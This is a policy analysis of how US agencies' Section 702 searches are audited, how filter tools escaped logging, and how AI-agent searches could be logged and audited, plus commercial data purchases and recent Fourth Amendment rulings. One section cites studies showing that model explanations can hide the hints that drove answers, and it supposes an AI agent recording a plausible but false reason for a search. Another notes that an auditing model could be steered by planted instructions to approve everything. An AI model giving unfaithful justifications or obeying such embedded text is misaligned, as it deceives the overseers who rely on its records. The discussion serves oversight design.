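Little is publicly known about how far any of this has gone. An ODNI booklet that argues for renewing Section 702 states that the NSA uses automation and machine learning to support its compliance staff and help audit searches. It gives no error rates and does not specify whether the tools include language models. Restore the Fourth quotes a news report that Anthropic told the Pentagon it was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. The group infers that the model would take in the whole database, but the report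 is evidence only that the company was willing to supply a model.

Just Security argues that agencies should have to show that retention limits, masking and query rules still work when models are in use. They could do much of this without exposing real secrets. An agency could plant the emails of invented Americans in a test copy of its database, let analysts use the model as usual, and then check whether the emails were deleted on time, whether anyone had learned the invented names, and which other systems had received a score.

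## How FBI searches are audited, and the filter tools that escaped the audit

Congress tightened the rules in 2024 because of how the FBI had searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. Since then, FBI lawyers have approved nearly all such searches in advance, and two teams of auditors have checked them afterwards. By the official count, the FBI now makes few of these searches, and few of them break the rules. But for years the count left out searches that agents made with a filter tool, and the Justice Department didn't notice until August 2024.

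### The searches that led to the audits

Justice Department reviewers found few problems with FBI searches in the first years of Section 702. From about 2016 they found many, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), often because agents had misunderstood the legal test. Agents could run a "batch job", a single command that searched for many names or numbers with one shared justification, so one misjudgment could produce thousands of improper searches. The FBI's software also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing.

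In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's search practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The bureau then required users to give a reason before reading an American's messages, but it let them pick the reason from a drop-down menu, and the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, agents searched for people arrested during protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. They had no specific facts suggesting the searches would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In May 2023, journalists reported a total of more than 278,000 improper searches, based on a newly released court opinion.

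In summer 2021 the FBI changed its software to leave out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That fall it replaced the menu with a written explanation. Searches for Americans fell from 3.17 million in the first half of 2021 to about 223,000 in the second. But much of that drop occurred because one user had run several enormous batches early in the year to look for possible victims of Russian hacking.

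The FBI's internal audits are better evidence of improvement. Auditors checked samples of searches across all FISA data and found that 82% met the legal test in the year to March 2021, and 96% in the nine months from July 2021. Most of the improvement therefore came before Congress acted.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 made many of these changes law. It also required the FBI to get approval before each search for a U.S. person, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days. The FBI must now tell congressional leaders, and usually the member concerned, when it searches for a member of Congress. Political appointees may not take part in approving batch searches or searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists.

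### How the FBI approves and audits a search

Suppose an FBI agent wants to search for the Ohio freight broker. The agent selects the option to include Section 702 data, labels the broker's email address as a U.S. person's, and writes the required justification. A lawyer reviews the request. The act also lets a supervisor approve the search, but as of October 2025 the FBI allowed only lawyers to do so. The system will not run the search until the agent enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval.

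After a search, the FBI's internal auditors check that the facts support it, that the right person approved it, and that the agent searched for exactly what the lawyer approved. The Justice Department's National Security Division checks separately and reports violations to the FISA Court and Congress. Agents who repeatedly make careless mistakes can lose access to the data, and officials who approve improper searches can face consequences.

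The internal auditors are the weaker of the two teams. During the inspector general's review, their national security unit had three employees, three contractors, more than a dozen vacancies and no lawyers of its own. The act's requirement for a Justice Department audit was due to end by April 20, 2026, and the inspector general urged the division to keep reviewing every search after that date.

Both audits depend on the agent labeling the search correctly. If the agent marks the broker's address as a foreigner's, the system doesn't require a lawyer's approval, and the Justice Department checks only a sample of such searches. Reviewers found more than 60,000 labeling errors in 2021, over 90% of which treated Americans as foreigners. In samples from the year after the act, they found 66 mislabeled searches for Americans, or 0.6% of the searches they checked. One employee relying on outdated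 guidance made 37 of them.

### The record since the reforms

The table gives the official number of FBI searches for U.S. persons in each year ending in November. It counts each search term only once, so its 2021 figure is lower than the often-quoted 3.4 million.

| Year | Searches for U.S. persons | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None to the default, which still included Section 702 data |
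| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software leaves out Section 702 data by default from the summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy Director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers must approve all batches; new disciplinary rules |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval and a later audit for each search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI rebuilds the filter tool so that it records searches |

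The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported that 98.5% of these searches followed the rules from April to November 2024. For the year to April 2025, the inspector general reported 127 violations in 9,089 searches, a compliance rate of 98.6%. That total includes repeated searches.

Few of the violations resembled those of 2020. Sixty-eight searches failed the legal test, 37 of them because of typing errors. An agent who misspells an address has no facts to justify searching for whoever uses the misspelled one. In another 13 cases, the agent left out a restriction, such as limiting the search to one type of case. Only 18 searches would have lacked enough facts even if entered correctly.

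Prior approval can fail too. One FBI employee correctly described seven planned searches as involving the news media, so the Deputy Director had to approve them. The lawyer who reviewed the form approved the searches without mentioning this requirement, and the employee ran all seven without the Deputy Director's approval.

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be making improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier. But the office warned that, given the bureau's history, one year of data was not enough to show whether the improvement would last. The office relied on the National Security Division's judgments instead of examining individual searches itself.

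FBI searches on sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches involve politicians, political organizations, journalists, religious groups and people prominent in them. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that it had not formally studied the increase, but attributed it to "significant operational need" and to employees becoming more familiar with the rules. The statistics don't show how many searches concerned politicians or whose politics were involved, which is what people worried about political spying would most want to know.

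The ban on political appointees approving sensitive searches is a limited safeguard because, according to the FBI, its director is the bureau's only political appointee. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became Deputy Director in March 2025, but the bureau appointed him to a career position, which allowed him to approve sensitive searches. Bongino declined an interview with the inspector general. The inspector general found no violations of the ban.

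### Whether agents now avoid proper searches

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that agents might be missing threats because they were running too few searches. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of punishment for honest mistakes. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". Many searches also find nothing, which gives agents another reason to think the effort isn't worth it.

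The evidence for this is second-hand. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves, and nobody had systematically studied why the number fell. Many of the searches that stopped were ones the FBI should never have made, or had made by accident under the old default.

The number of searches rose by about a third in 2025. Some of the increase may have come from prosecutions already under way, since searches for evidence to use in court cases reached 1,081 that year, counting repeats, and the FBI said it had more material to disclose to defendants. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investigators had become more confident.

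The Justice Department also told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff about anecdotal evidence that some agents were reading through Section 702 data instead of searching it. Reading it would avoid the approval process, but it would be slow and would show agents more messages from people who had nothing to do with their case. The filter tool made it easier to find one person's messages without a formal search.

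### The tool that listed a target's contacts

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had offered the tool, called a participants filter, since 2014. Suppose an FBI investigator searches for the account of the shipping agent in Dubai. Because the shipping agent is a foreigner abroad, the search needs a foreign intelligence purpose but not a lawyer's approval. The search returns thousands of messages, and the filter lists the people he corresponded with and how often each appears. The investigator can then click the Ohio freight broker's name to read her messages.

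If the agent had typed her address into the main search box, the system would have required a lawyer's approval and a written reason. Clicking on her name brought up much the same emails without either, and left no record for the auditors.

Justice Department lawyers had no access to the FBI's system and sometimes watched employees use it during visits. During a field office review in August 2024, they noticed the filter and questioned whether clicking on a participant counted as a new search. The department told the FISA Court that it was looking into this, and the court ordered it to report back.

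In February 2025, the department reported that the filter ran a new search of the raw data, using the selected person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting messages the agent had already found. It therefore had to follow all the rules for queries. The FBI switched it off that month.

In its March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the department had no historical data to show whether the earlier searches had been proper. The court still approved the Section 702 procedures for another year. Later in 2025, the FBI turned the filter back on after changing it to record each search and prompt users for the required approval and reasons.

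In the same opinion, the court described problems with automatic alerts the FBI had used, which marked messages and might have involved queries. Other software could treat a marked message as one that somebody had reviewed, and keep it longer. The FBI could not tell which marks had come from alerts, so it could not determine how many messages it had kept too long.

In another case, a coding error stopped the FBI's system from deleting emails and chats without attachments, so the bureau wrongly kept more than 72 million items, including some collected under Section 702. Employees opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates, and the FBI sent out information from expired items 193 times. It later deleted all but 380 items, which it was holding for litigation or until it finished recalling reports that had used them.

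One NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had targeted under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the Section 702 test. The government argued that its internal policies made the two standards equivalent in practice. The court was not fully convinced and asked for more information.

### How serious the missing searches were

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff concluded that the filter had probably posed minimal privacy risks. Except in rare cases, it showed an agent only messages that the original search had already found. The Justice Department thought that if the original search was proper, most of the filtered searches would probably have met the legal test too.

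The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the same episode "evasion" and a systemic violation of the 2024 act. It argues that nobody can know how many times the FBI searched for Americans in 2024, or whether agents abused the tool, because the auditors never saw those searches.

The staff's argument is strongest when the first search is narrow. If it returns 50 messages, the agent could read them all in an afternoon, and picking out the broker's messages adds little. But a search of a busy trader's account might return 50,000. The broker's emails would be hard to find among them without the filter, so using it would remove a practical protection for her. Most of the filtered searches may have met the general test for foreign intelligence, but searches for Americans would still have lacked the written reasons and approvals that Congress required.

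The Brennan Center is right that the official count is incomplete, and the number of uncounted searches could be large. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year to April 2025. If 1,500 of them had each used the filter on an American once a month, they would have made 18,000 unrecorded searches in a year, more than three times the official total for 2024.

The reported fall in searches may still have been real. The filter had existed since 2014, so the counts for earlier years left out its searches too. No records show whether agents began using it more because ordinary searches had become harder. If they did, some of the reported fall was only a switch from one tool to another. If they used it about as often as before, the total still fell.

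The word "evasion" is less well supported if it means that the FBI built the tool to avoid the rules. The filter was four years old when Congress first defined a query in 2018, and the Justice Department reported it to the court soon after noticing it. The failure was that for years nobody checked whether the filter complied with the newer rules.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

The FISA Court found a similar problem in March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, which draws on New York Times and Washington Post articles. The FBI was reportedly using another filter tool without following the 2024 act, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), relaying WIRED's reporting, says the court objected because analysts could pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records.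 The court still approved Section 702 surveillance for another year.

If these accounts are accurate, this problem is harder to fix than the first. In February 2025 the Justice Department itself concluded that the first filter ran queries. By 2026 it had apparently accepted the new tools, which suggests it disagreed with the court about what counts as a query. The department might argue that sorting messages already on a screen retrieves nothing new, and that requiring a lawyer's approval to sort them would force agents to read more irrelevant messages.

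The government has reportedly appealed the ruling to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court. A loss there might not settle the matter, because Congress could change the law. In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that the government could not use Section 702 to compel a particular company to help, because the company did not fit the law's definition of a communications provider. The government lost its appeal in 2023, and Congress widened the definition in 2024.

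The public cannot check the reports about the filter tools while the FISA Court's 2026 opinion remains secret. The government published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, but *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the government had missed the legal deadline for the 2026 opinion. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff asked Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24.

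The secrecy also makes the official figures for 2025 hard to interpret. The Brennan Center argues that all three agencies' counts of searches for Americans are incomplete because they leave out searches made with the newer tools. Even a perfect compliance rate would cover only the searches the agencies had recorded.

### What the auditors could not see

The auditors worked from lists of searches that the FBI's software had recorded. They could spot a mistyped address or a missing approval, but the filtered searches weren't on the lists, so more auditors would not have found them. The Justice Department found the filter tool only because its lawyers watched people use the system.

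A small change in the software can also take an action off the list. A filter could load all of the shipping agent's messages and hide everyone's except the broker's, instead of running a new search. The FBI agent would see the same emails, but the government could argue more strongly that no new query had taken place.

Auditors would likewise see an agent's question to a language model only if the agency treated it as a query and recorded it.

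## Auditing AI analysis at scale

The filter tool's searches were missing from the auditors' lists. If the FBI treated everything an AI agent did with Section 702 data as a query and recorded it, nothing the agent did would be missing, but the lists could grow too long for people to check.

### The cost of reviewing every search

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an FBI supervisor or lawyer now approves every search that the bureau identifies as being for an American, and each search is audited twice afterwards. The FBI's seven-person audit team can keep up because the bureau used only 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025.

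An AI agent may run dozens of searches to answer one question. If 2,000 FBI employees each gave an AI agent one task every working day, and the agent ran 20 searches per task, the total would be 10 million searches a year. Many of these would not be for Americans, but in early 2021 one user's batch jobs alone took the FBI's searches for Americans into the millions.

The table assumes that a review takes ten minutes, that reviewers cost $50 an hour and that a work-year has 2,000 hours.

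| | 7,413 searches | 10 million searches |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at 98.5% compliance | About 111 | 150,000 |
| Time for one review of each search | 0.6 work-years | About 830 work-years |
| Time for all three reviews | 1.9 work-years | 2,500 work-years |
| Cost of one review of each search | About $62,000 | About $83 million |

Seven auditors would need about 120 years to check 10 million searches. To keep violations at 111, the compliance rate would have to rise from 98.5% to about 99.999%.

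The FBI could respond by reviewing fewer searches. An official fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), says the 2024 act does not require the bureau's own auditors to review every search.

Another option is to review tasks instead of searches. The 10 million searches would come from 500,000 tasks, and reviewing each task once would take about 42 work-years. The FBI already does something similar with batch jobs, where a lawyer approves the whole batch. If two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the legal test, auditors count all 50 searches as violations. Batch jobs accounted for 3,486 searches in 2025, up from 673 the year before.

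Few batch searches have broken the rules since lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023. Those that did generally resulted from a misunderstanding between the lawyer and the user about what the lawyer had approved. Such misunderstandings would be harder to avoid with an AI agent. It chooses its second search after reading the results of its first, so the lawyer would have no complete list of searches to approve.

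### What random samples find and miss

If a share p of all searches break the rules, the chance that n randomly chosen searches include no violation is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 searches, auditors therefore need to check about 30,000 searches. That would take 2.5 work-years, and the sample would need to be about the same size whether it was drawn from 10 million searches or a billion.

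A sample of 30,000 would also measure common violations well. If 1.5% of the sample broke the rules, the true rate would probably be between 1.36% and 1.64%.

These figures hold only if the auditors draw the sample from all searches. When the Justice Department relied on samples, it usually visited 20 to 30 field offices a year, generally reviewed 90 days of searches in each, and got to some small offices only once every four years. One person could distort the results. The FBI's overall violation rate was 5.29% from December 2023 to May 2024, but would have been 1.61% without the searches of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

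AI could make some errors easier to find. If every office used the same model, a flaw in it would affect searches everywhere, and even a modest random sample would probably include some of the affected searches.

Random samples are much worse at finding abuse aimed at a few people. Suppose an official runs 100 improper searches on a dozen journalists. Among 10 million searches, a sample of 30,000 has only a 26% chance of including even one of them. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to check about 295,000 searches, which would take 25 work-years. If the official ran only ten improper searches, auditors would have to check about 2.6 million. They would also have to recognize that a sampled search was improper, even though the official may have written a plausible reason for it.

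Auditors can do better by choosing searches according to risk. They could check every search for a politician or journalist, since there were only 839 searches in the FBI's sensitive categories in 2025. The CTIVD, which independently oversees the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (the AIVD and MIVD), used a risk-based sample to choose bulk datasets for close study in its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026). A risk-based sample can't give the overall violation rate, so auditors would also need a random sample.

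Auditors could also sort the log by the person searched for rather than by user. A dozen journalists whom one official kept looking up would then stand out. But the sorted log would be a list of everyone the government had taken an interest in, and officials could abuse that too.

### What a usable log contains

For each FBI search, auditors see the written justification, the search term, the date and the analyst's name. They can learn a good deal from this when a person has typed the term. But suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to find out who arranges freight for the missile network. The agent runs 20 searches, reads 4,000 messages, shows the analyst 12 of them and names the Ohio freight broker. An auditor would need a longer record to reconstruct what the agent did.

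| What to record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The analyst's instruction and any standing instructions from the agency | Whether the task had a lawful purpose |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the same system gives the same result again |
| Every tool call, meaning each search or other action the model takes through software | Whether it searched for an American without approval |
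| The records the model read | How much private correspondence it analyzed |
| The records it showed to a person | What the analyst could have learned |
| The model's output | Whether the messages support the answer |
| The person responsible | Who has to explain the task |

A log of only the messages shown to the analyst would omit 3,988 of the 4,000 messages the model processed. The FISA Court's view that processing barely intrudes on privacy gives agencies little legal reason to record the rest. But without that record, nobody could check whether the model had ignored a message that cleared the broker.

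The log should also cover AI tools that don't run searches. Most of the FBI's uses of AI in 2025 were for translation, transcription, summarization, triage and identity matching, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. If a triage tool puts the broker's email at the top of an analyst's list, it affects the broker as much as a search might.

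Building such logs into existing systems is difficult, as the Dutch services have found. The CTIVD concluded that their records of who had opened which data were an inadequate safeguard against unauthorized use. It recommended better logs and research into automated data lineage, which tracks where each piece of data came from, how the services used it and where it ended up. The Dutch government accepted both recommendations in *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). But it warned that the level of detail would depend partly on what was technically feasible, and that the benefits of data lineage had to justify the storage required.

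Storage is a weaker objection for a new AI system. If each of 10 million searches read 200 records, and each record had a 16-byte identifier, the full list of records read would take up 32 gigabytes and fit on a phone. The Dutch problem comes largely from older technology, since the services keep bulk data in many systems without central control.

Logs also have to outlast the software that creates them. The FBI could not tell staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board how its 2021 change to the default search settings had affected searches for foreigners. The FBI blamed "the shutdown of a critical system and loss of personnel".

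### Why a model's stated reason may not be the real one

An AI agent could write a justification for every search, and the justifications would probably read well. But a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the search.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but an auditor can't assume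 so without testing them.

In the freight broker's case, an AI agent might search for her because of her surname but record as its reason that her company ships machine parts. The company does ship them, so an auditor who checked the recorded reason would find it true.

People hide their reasons as well, but the CTIVD can require intelligence staff to answer its questions and can hear them under oath. With a model, an experiment is more useful than questioning. Auditors could change the broker's surname in a copy of the data and see whether the AI agent still searches for her. They would have to run each version many times, because a model's behavior varies between runs. They would also need the original model and the records it read, so the log has to identify both.

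### Using AI to audit AI

A model could check every search for far less than human reviewers would cost. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, reading 2,000 tokens of log entries for each of 10 million searches would cost $20,000. Rereading the 200 messages behind each search as well, at 500 tokens per message, would bring the total to about $1 million. Having a person review each search once would cost $83 million.

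Suppose the auditing model catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of proper searches. With 150,000 violations among 10 million searches, it would flag 148,500 of them, along with 98,500 proper searches. People could check all 247,000 flags in about 21 work-years. About 60% of the flags would be correct, because violations are much more common than planned attacks.

The auditing model might do much worse if it tended to make the same misjudgments as the AI agent. Both might take the broker's poor English as evidence that she was foreign, and the auditor would then approve a search that should have gone to a lawyer. If the auditor repeated half of the AI agent's misjudgments, it would miss about 75,000 violations instead of 1,500.

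Human auditors already duplicate each other's work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the FBI's auditors would achieve more if their work complemented the Justice Department's instead of repeating it. For AI analysis, ordinary software could enforce exact rules, such as a requirement that the search term match the one a lawyer approved. A model from a different developer could assess whether the facts justified the search, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

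People would then check a random sample of the searches that the auditing model had passed. If they found no violations in a sample of 30,000, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 of all the passed searches broke the rules. They could also plant known violations in the log to measure how many the model caught.

An auditing model can also be manipulated. If it rereads intercepted messages, one might contain text written to influence it, such as an instruction to approve everything.

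Who controls the auditing model also matters. In March 2025 the FBI told its internal audit office that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the next month. Staff and overseers could see that change, but an agency could weaken an AI auditor by editing its instructions or raising the score needed for a flag, and few people would have to know.

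An outside body should therefore choose the model, control its instructions and receive its results directly. The Justice Department could do this for the FBI. But the department had reportedly approved the newer filter tools that the FISA Court objected to, so the court and Congress would also need access to the results.

### Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic proofs

An agency could edit its log after an abuse. One defense is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each log entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

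hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry also changes every later hash. If the agency sent the latest hash to the FISA Court each evening, the court could detect any subsequent change to that day's entries, though the hash would reveal nothing useful about the searches.

Cryptography can also show that an agency followed a rule without revealing the case. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed an influential design in 2018 to make courts' secret surveillance orders publicly accountable. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes it as a combination of three techniques:

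- **A tamper-proof ledger.** A judge who issues a secret order posts a commitment to it, a coded value that fixes the order's contents without revealing them. Investigators and companies post commitments to their own actions.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, for example that a demand for data matches an order the judge issued.
- **Multi-party computation.** Several courts jointly calculate a total, such as the number of orders issued, without showing one another their own figures.

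Goldwasser and another researcher had already applied zero-knowledge proofs to secret surveillance under FISA. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) dealt with contact chaining, in which investigators trace a target's contacts and then those people's contacts. One weakness it identified is that a rogue official could alter a phone company's data to incriminate someone, and zero-knowledge proofs might be needed to prevent this.

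These methods work best for exact rules. An agency could prove that all 10 million search terms were on an approved list, or that each search had a lawyer's digital signature. It couldn't use these methods to prove that a search was "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, because no formula defines that standard.

A chain of hashes also can't show that the log is complete, because the chain stays valid even if a filter tool never writes to the log. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) examines transparent decryption, which addresses this problem. The data stays encrypted, and automated "trustees" help decrypt it only after confirming that the request is in a log. Charities or foundations could run the trustees, so an agency couldn't secretly read the data by itself.

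Language models make transparent decryption harder to apply. To index 250 million messages by meaning, a model has to read all of them, so the log would record 250 million decryptions before anyone asked a question. Later searches could use the model's index and summaries without decrypting the messages again. The protection would therefore also have to cover everything the model derived from the messages. By 2023 a company had begun building products based on transparent decryption, but no intelligence agency is publicly known to use it.

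### Overseers with direct access to agency systems

Justice Department lawyers had to visit the FBI to discover its filter tool. The Dutch overseer has direct access to all relevant information and systems of the intelligence services, according to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). It can also enter their premises and bring in outside experts.

For its June 2026 report on bulk data, the CTIVD searched the services' systems itself, interviewed staff and followed selected datasets from preparation to deletion. It found several cases in which employees could still open restricted data although they no longer had permission, or had never had it. Not all of the findings came from direct access, since the services had reported some incidents themselves. The CTIVD published the report with no secret version or annex, while the FISA Court's 2026 opinion on filter tools is still classified.

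According to the report, AI could make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive. The CTIVD wanted the services to have a method for deciding when to assess datasets together, because investigators can combine what they find in each. The government rejected this, arguing that nearly every dataset could be combined with others, so even data that reveals little about people would fall under strict access rules. That is a reasonable objection to classifying each dataset by the most intrusive combination it could be part of. But a model that can search every dataset at once makes the CTIVD's concern more serious. The services could address both concerns by applying stricter rules only when someone combines datasets.

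The two sides also disagreed less than it might seem about using bulk data to build tools. In *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), the campaign group Bits of Freedom objects that the services used bulk data to train computer models, which is not permitted. The government replied to the CTIVD that it exempts data used to support operations only when the data is mainly technical and the intrusion on privacy is small. But it accepted that the exemption has no legal basis and promised to address it in a new intelligence law.

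In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory inquiry into AI and automated data analysis at both services. It aims to map how the services use these tools and what risks the tools create for citizens, then decide whether to investigate the legality of those uses. The CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (July 2026) examined how the services filter communications they intercept in bulk, and found that limited capacity, including storage, led them to discard additional data. Cheaper storage could weaken that limit, just as AI weakens the limit on how much the services can read.

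Some of the CTIVD's decisions are binding. The services may keep bulk data obtained with special powers, such as hacking, for 18 months. A minister can then extend the period by a year at a time, subject to binding oversight by the CTIVD. A separate body, the TIB, reviews requests to use intrusive powers before the services act. It handled 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025.

DutchNews (2026) reported in September that the Dutch government plans to let its intelligence services track and collect data on anyone they consider a threat without prior permission. Hugo Hillenaar, the chairman of the CTIVD, was among the overseers who warned about the plans. If prior approval disappears, oversight will have to rely more on inspections during and after operations.

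Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can also demand access to agency systems and has a panel of technical advisers. But legal access doesn't guarantee that an overseer will know where to look. In January 2023 a British tribunal ruled that the security service MI5 had seriously failed to follow the rules on storing and deleting surveillance data since late 2014. MI5 did not report the problem to the commissioner until February 2019.

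Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) opened an inquiry into AI on October 27, 2025. NSIRA announced its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) in a letter to the prime minister and twelve other ministers, with copies to agencies ranging from the signals intelligence service to the tax authority. NSIRA can see all of their information, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet secrets. It plans to examine how departments define, use and govern AI, and may inspect some technical systems itself. In its last status update, in December 2025, NSIRA listed the review as in progress.

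The Dutch and Canadian inquiries both start by establishing how agencies use AI, so even overseers with broad legal access apparently did not yet fully understand that use.

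## Personal data that agencies buy

An agency can learn a lot about an American without intercepting anything. The FBI could find out where the Ohio freight broker went last month by serving a warrant on her phone company, or by paying a data broker, a company that gathers personal information from many sources and sells it. Intelligence agencies call this kind of data commercially available information.

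### How phone data reaches an agency

Much of the data comes from online advertising. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* describes real-time bidding, the automatic auction that decides which ad someone sees:

1. A person opens an app or web page that has space for an ad.
2. The phone sends out its internet address, its device type and, if it has GPS, its latitude and longitude.
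3. Advertisers' software receives these details and bids within milliseconds.
4. The winner's ad appears, but the losing bidders have received the details too.

A data broker with access to the auctions can save the details and sell them, sometimes through a government contractor. Other brokers pay app developers to include code that reports a phone's location directly.

The records usually contain an advertising ID instead of a name. But a phone that is at one address most nights probably belongs to someone who lives there, and property records may give the name.

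Phone users rarely agree to the sale of their data in any meaningful way. Tokson (2024) points out that the explanations people see when an app asks for their data are often misleading and typically don't mention that the company may sell it. Someone who shares her location with a weather app to get a forecast may not realize that the company could sell that information.

No court reviews the purchase because the agency isn't seeking to compel anyone to hand over data. It signs a contract with a willing seller, and its own lawyers and managers approve the deal. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* says that getting the data then depends on the agency's budget rather than on probable cause.

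### What agencies have bought

According to Just Security, the news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The purchase also covered other apps with millions of American users. Just having the prayer app probably reveals a person's religion.

In January 2021, the military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from phones, including phones in the United States. The DIA said its analysts had searched the U.S. data in five investigations over two and a half years.

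The largest known purchase is of internet traffic data. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a worldwide database that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Some of the records show people's browsing history or the contents of their communications. The database adds about 400 times as many records in a day as the number of communications the NSA collected under Section 702 in all of 2011. The comparison is rough because a traffic record may show only that two computers connected.

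According to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Wyden wrote in March 2026 that the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection had also bought phone location or browsing data. The Defense Department admits buying commercial data but has not said how much.

### What Carpenter and Chatrie decided

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If it applied to phone locations, the government could buy or demand them without a warrant.

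In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had connected to. Police investigating a series of store robberies had required phone companies to hand over Timothy Carpenter's records. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and that police generally need a warrant. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of dialed numbers, and that people can't live a normal life without a phone that creates them.

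*Chatrie* extended this in June 2026 to two hours of Google's location records. Google could locate a phone to within 20 meters, typically 720 times a day, whereas Carpenter's records had placed him in an area of at least an eighth of a square mile about 101 times a day.

The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to share his location by turning on an optional feature. The Supreme Court replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, so the government's argument would have left very little protected.

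### Whether buying the data avoids the warrant rule

The DIA told Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. The government argues that both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned companies that had to obey a legal demand, whereas a data broker sells by choice. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and it doesn't normally regulate purchases on the open market. In 1985, for example, the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not carried out a search.

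Orin Kerr concluded that the government may buy location data without a warrant, according to pogowasright.org's *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). Rahbar (2022) argues in *Laundering Data* that such purchases violate *Carpenter*.

The wording of *Chatrie* leaves open whether buying location data counts as a search. The majority describes police as conducting a search when they "acquire", "access" or "demand" location data. Only "demand" clearly excludes a purchase, and no justice discussed purchases.

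The majority's reasoning is harder for the government to get around. The justices worried that officials could look up anyone's past movements with almost no effort, and paying for the records doesn't change that. They also wrote that ordinary phone use does not count as sharing information that companies can freely pass to the government. Justice Alito complained in dissent that police would need a warrant whenever they got phone location data from a third party. That reading would cover purchases, but a dissenting justice has a reason to make the majority's rule sound as broad as possible.

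The government's best argument is that people can hardly expect privacy in something any advertiser can buy. Tokson answers that the data is still "functionally private". A company may be able to buy the freight broker's movements, but her neighbors and employer don't normally see them.

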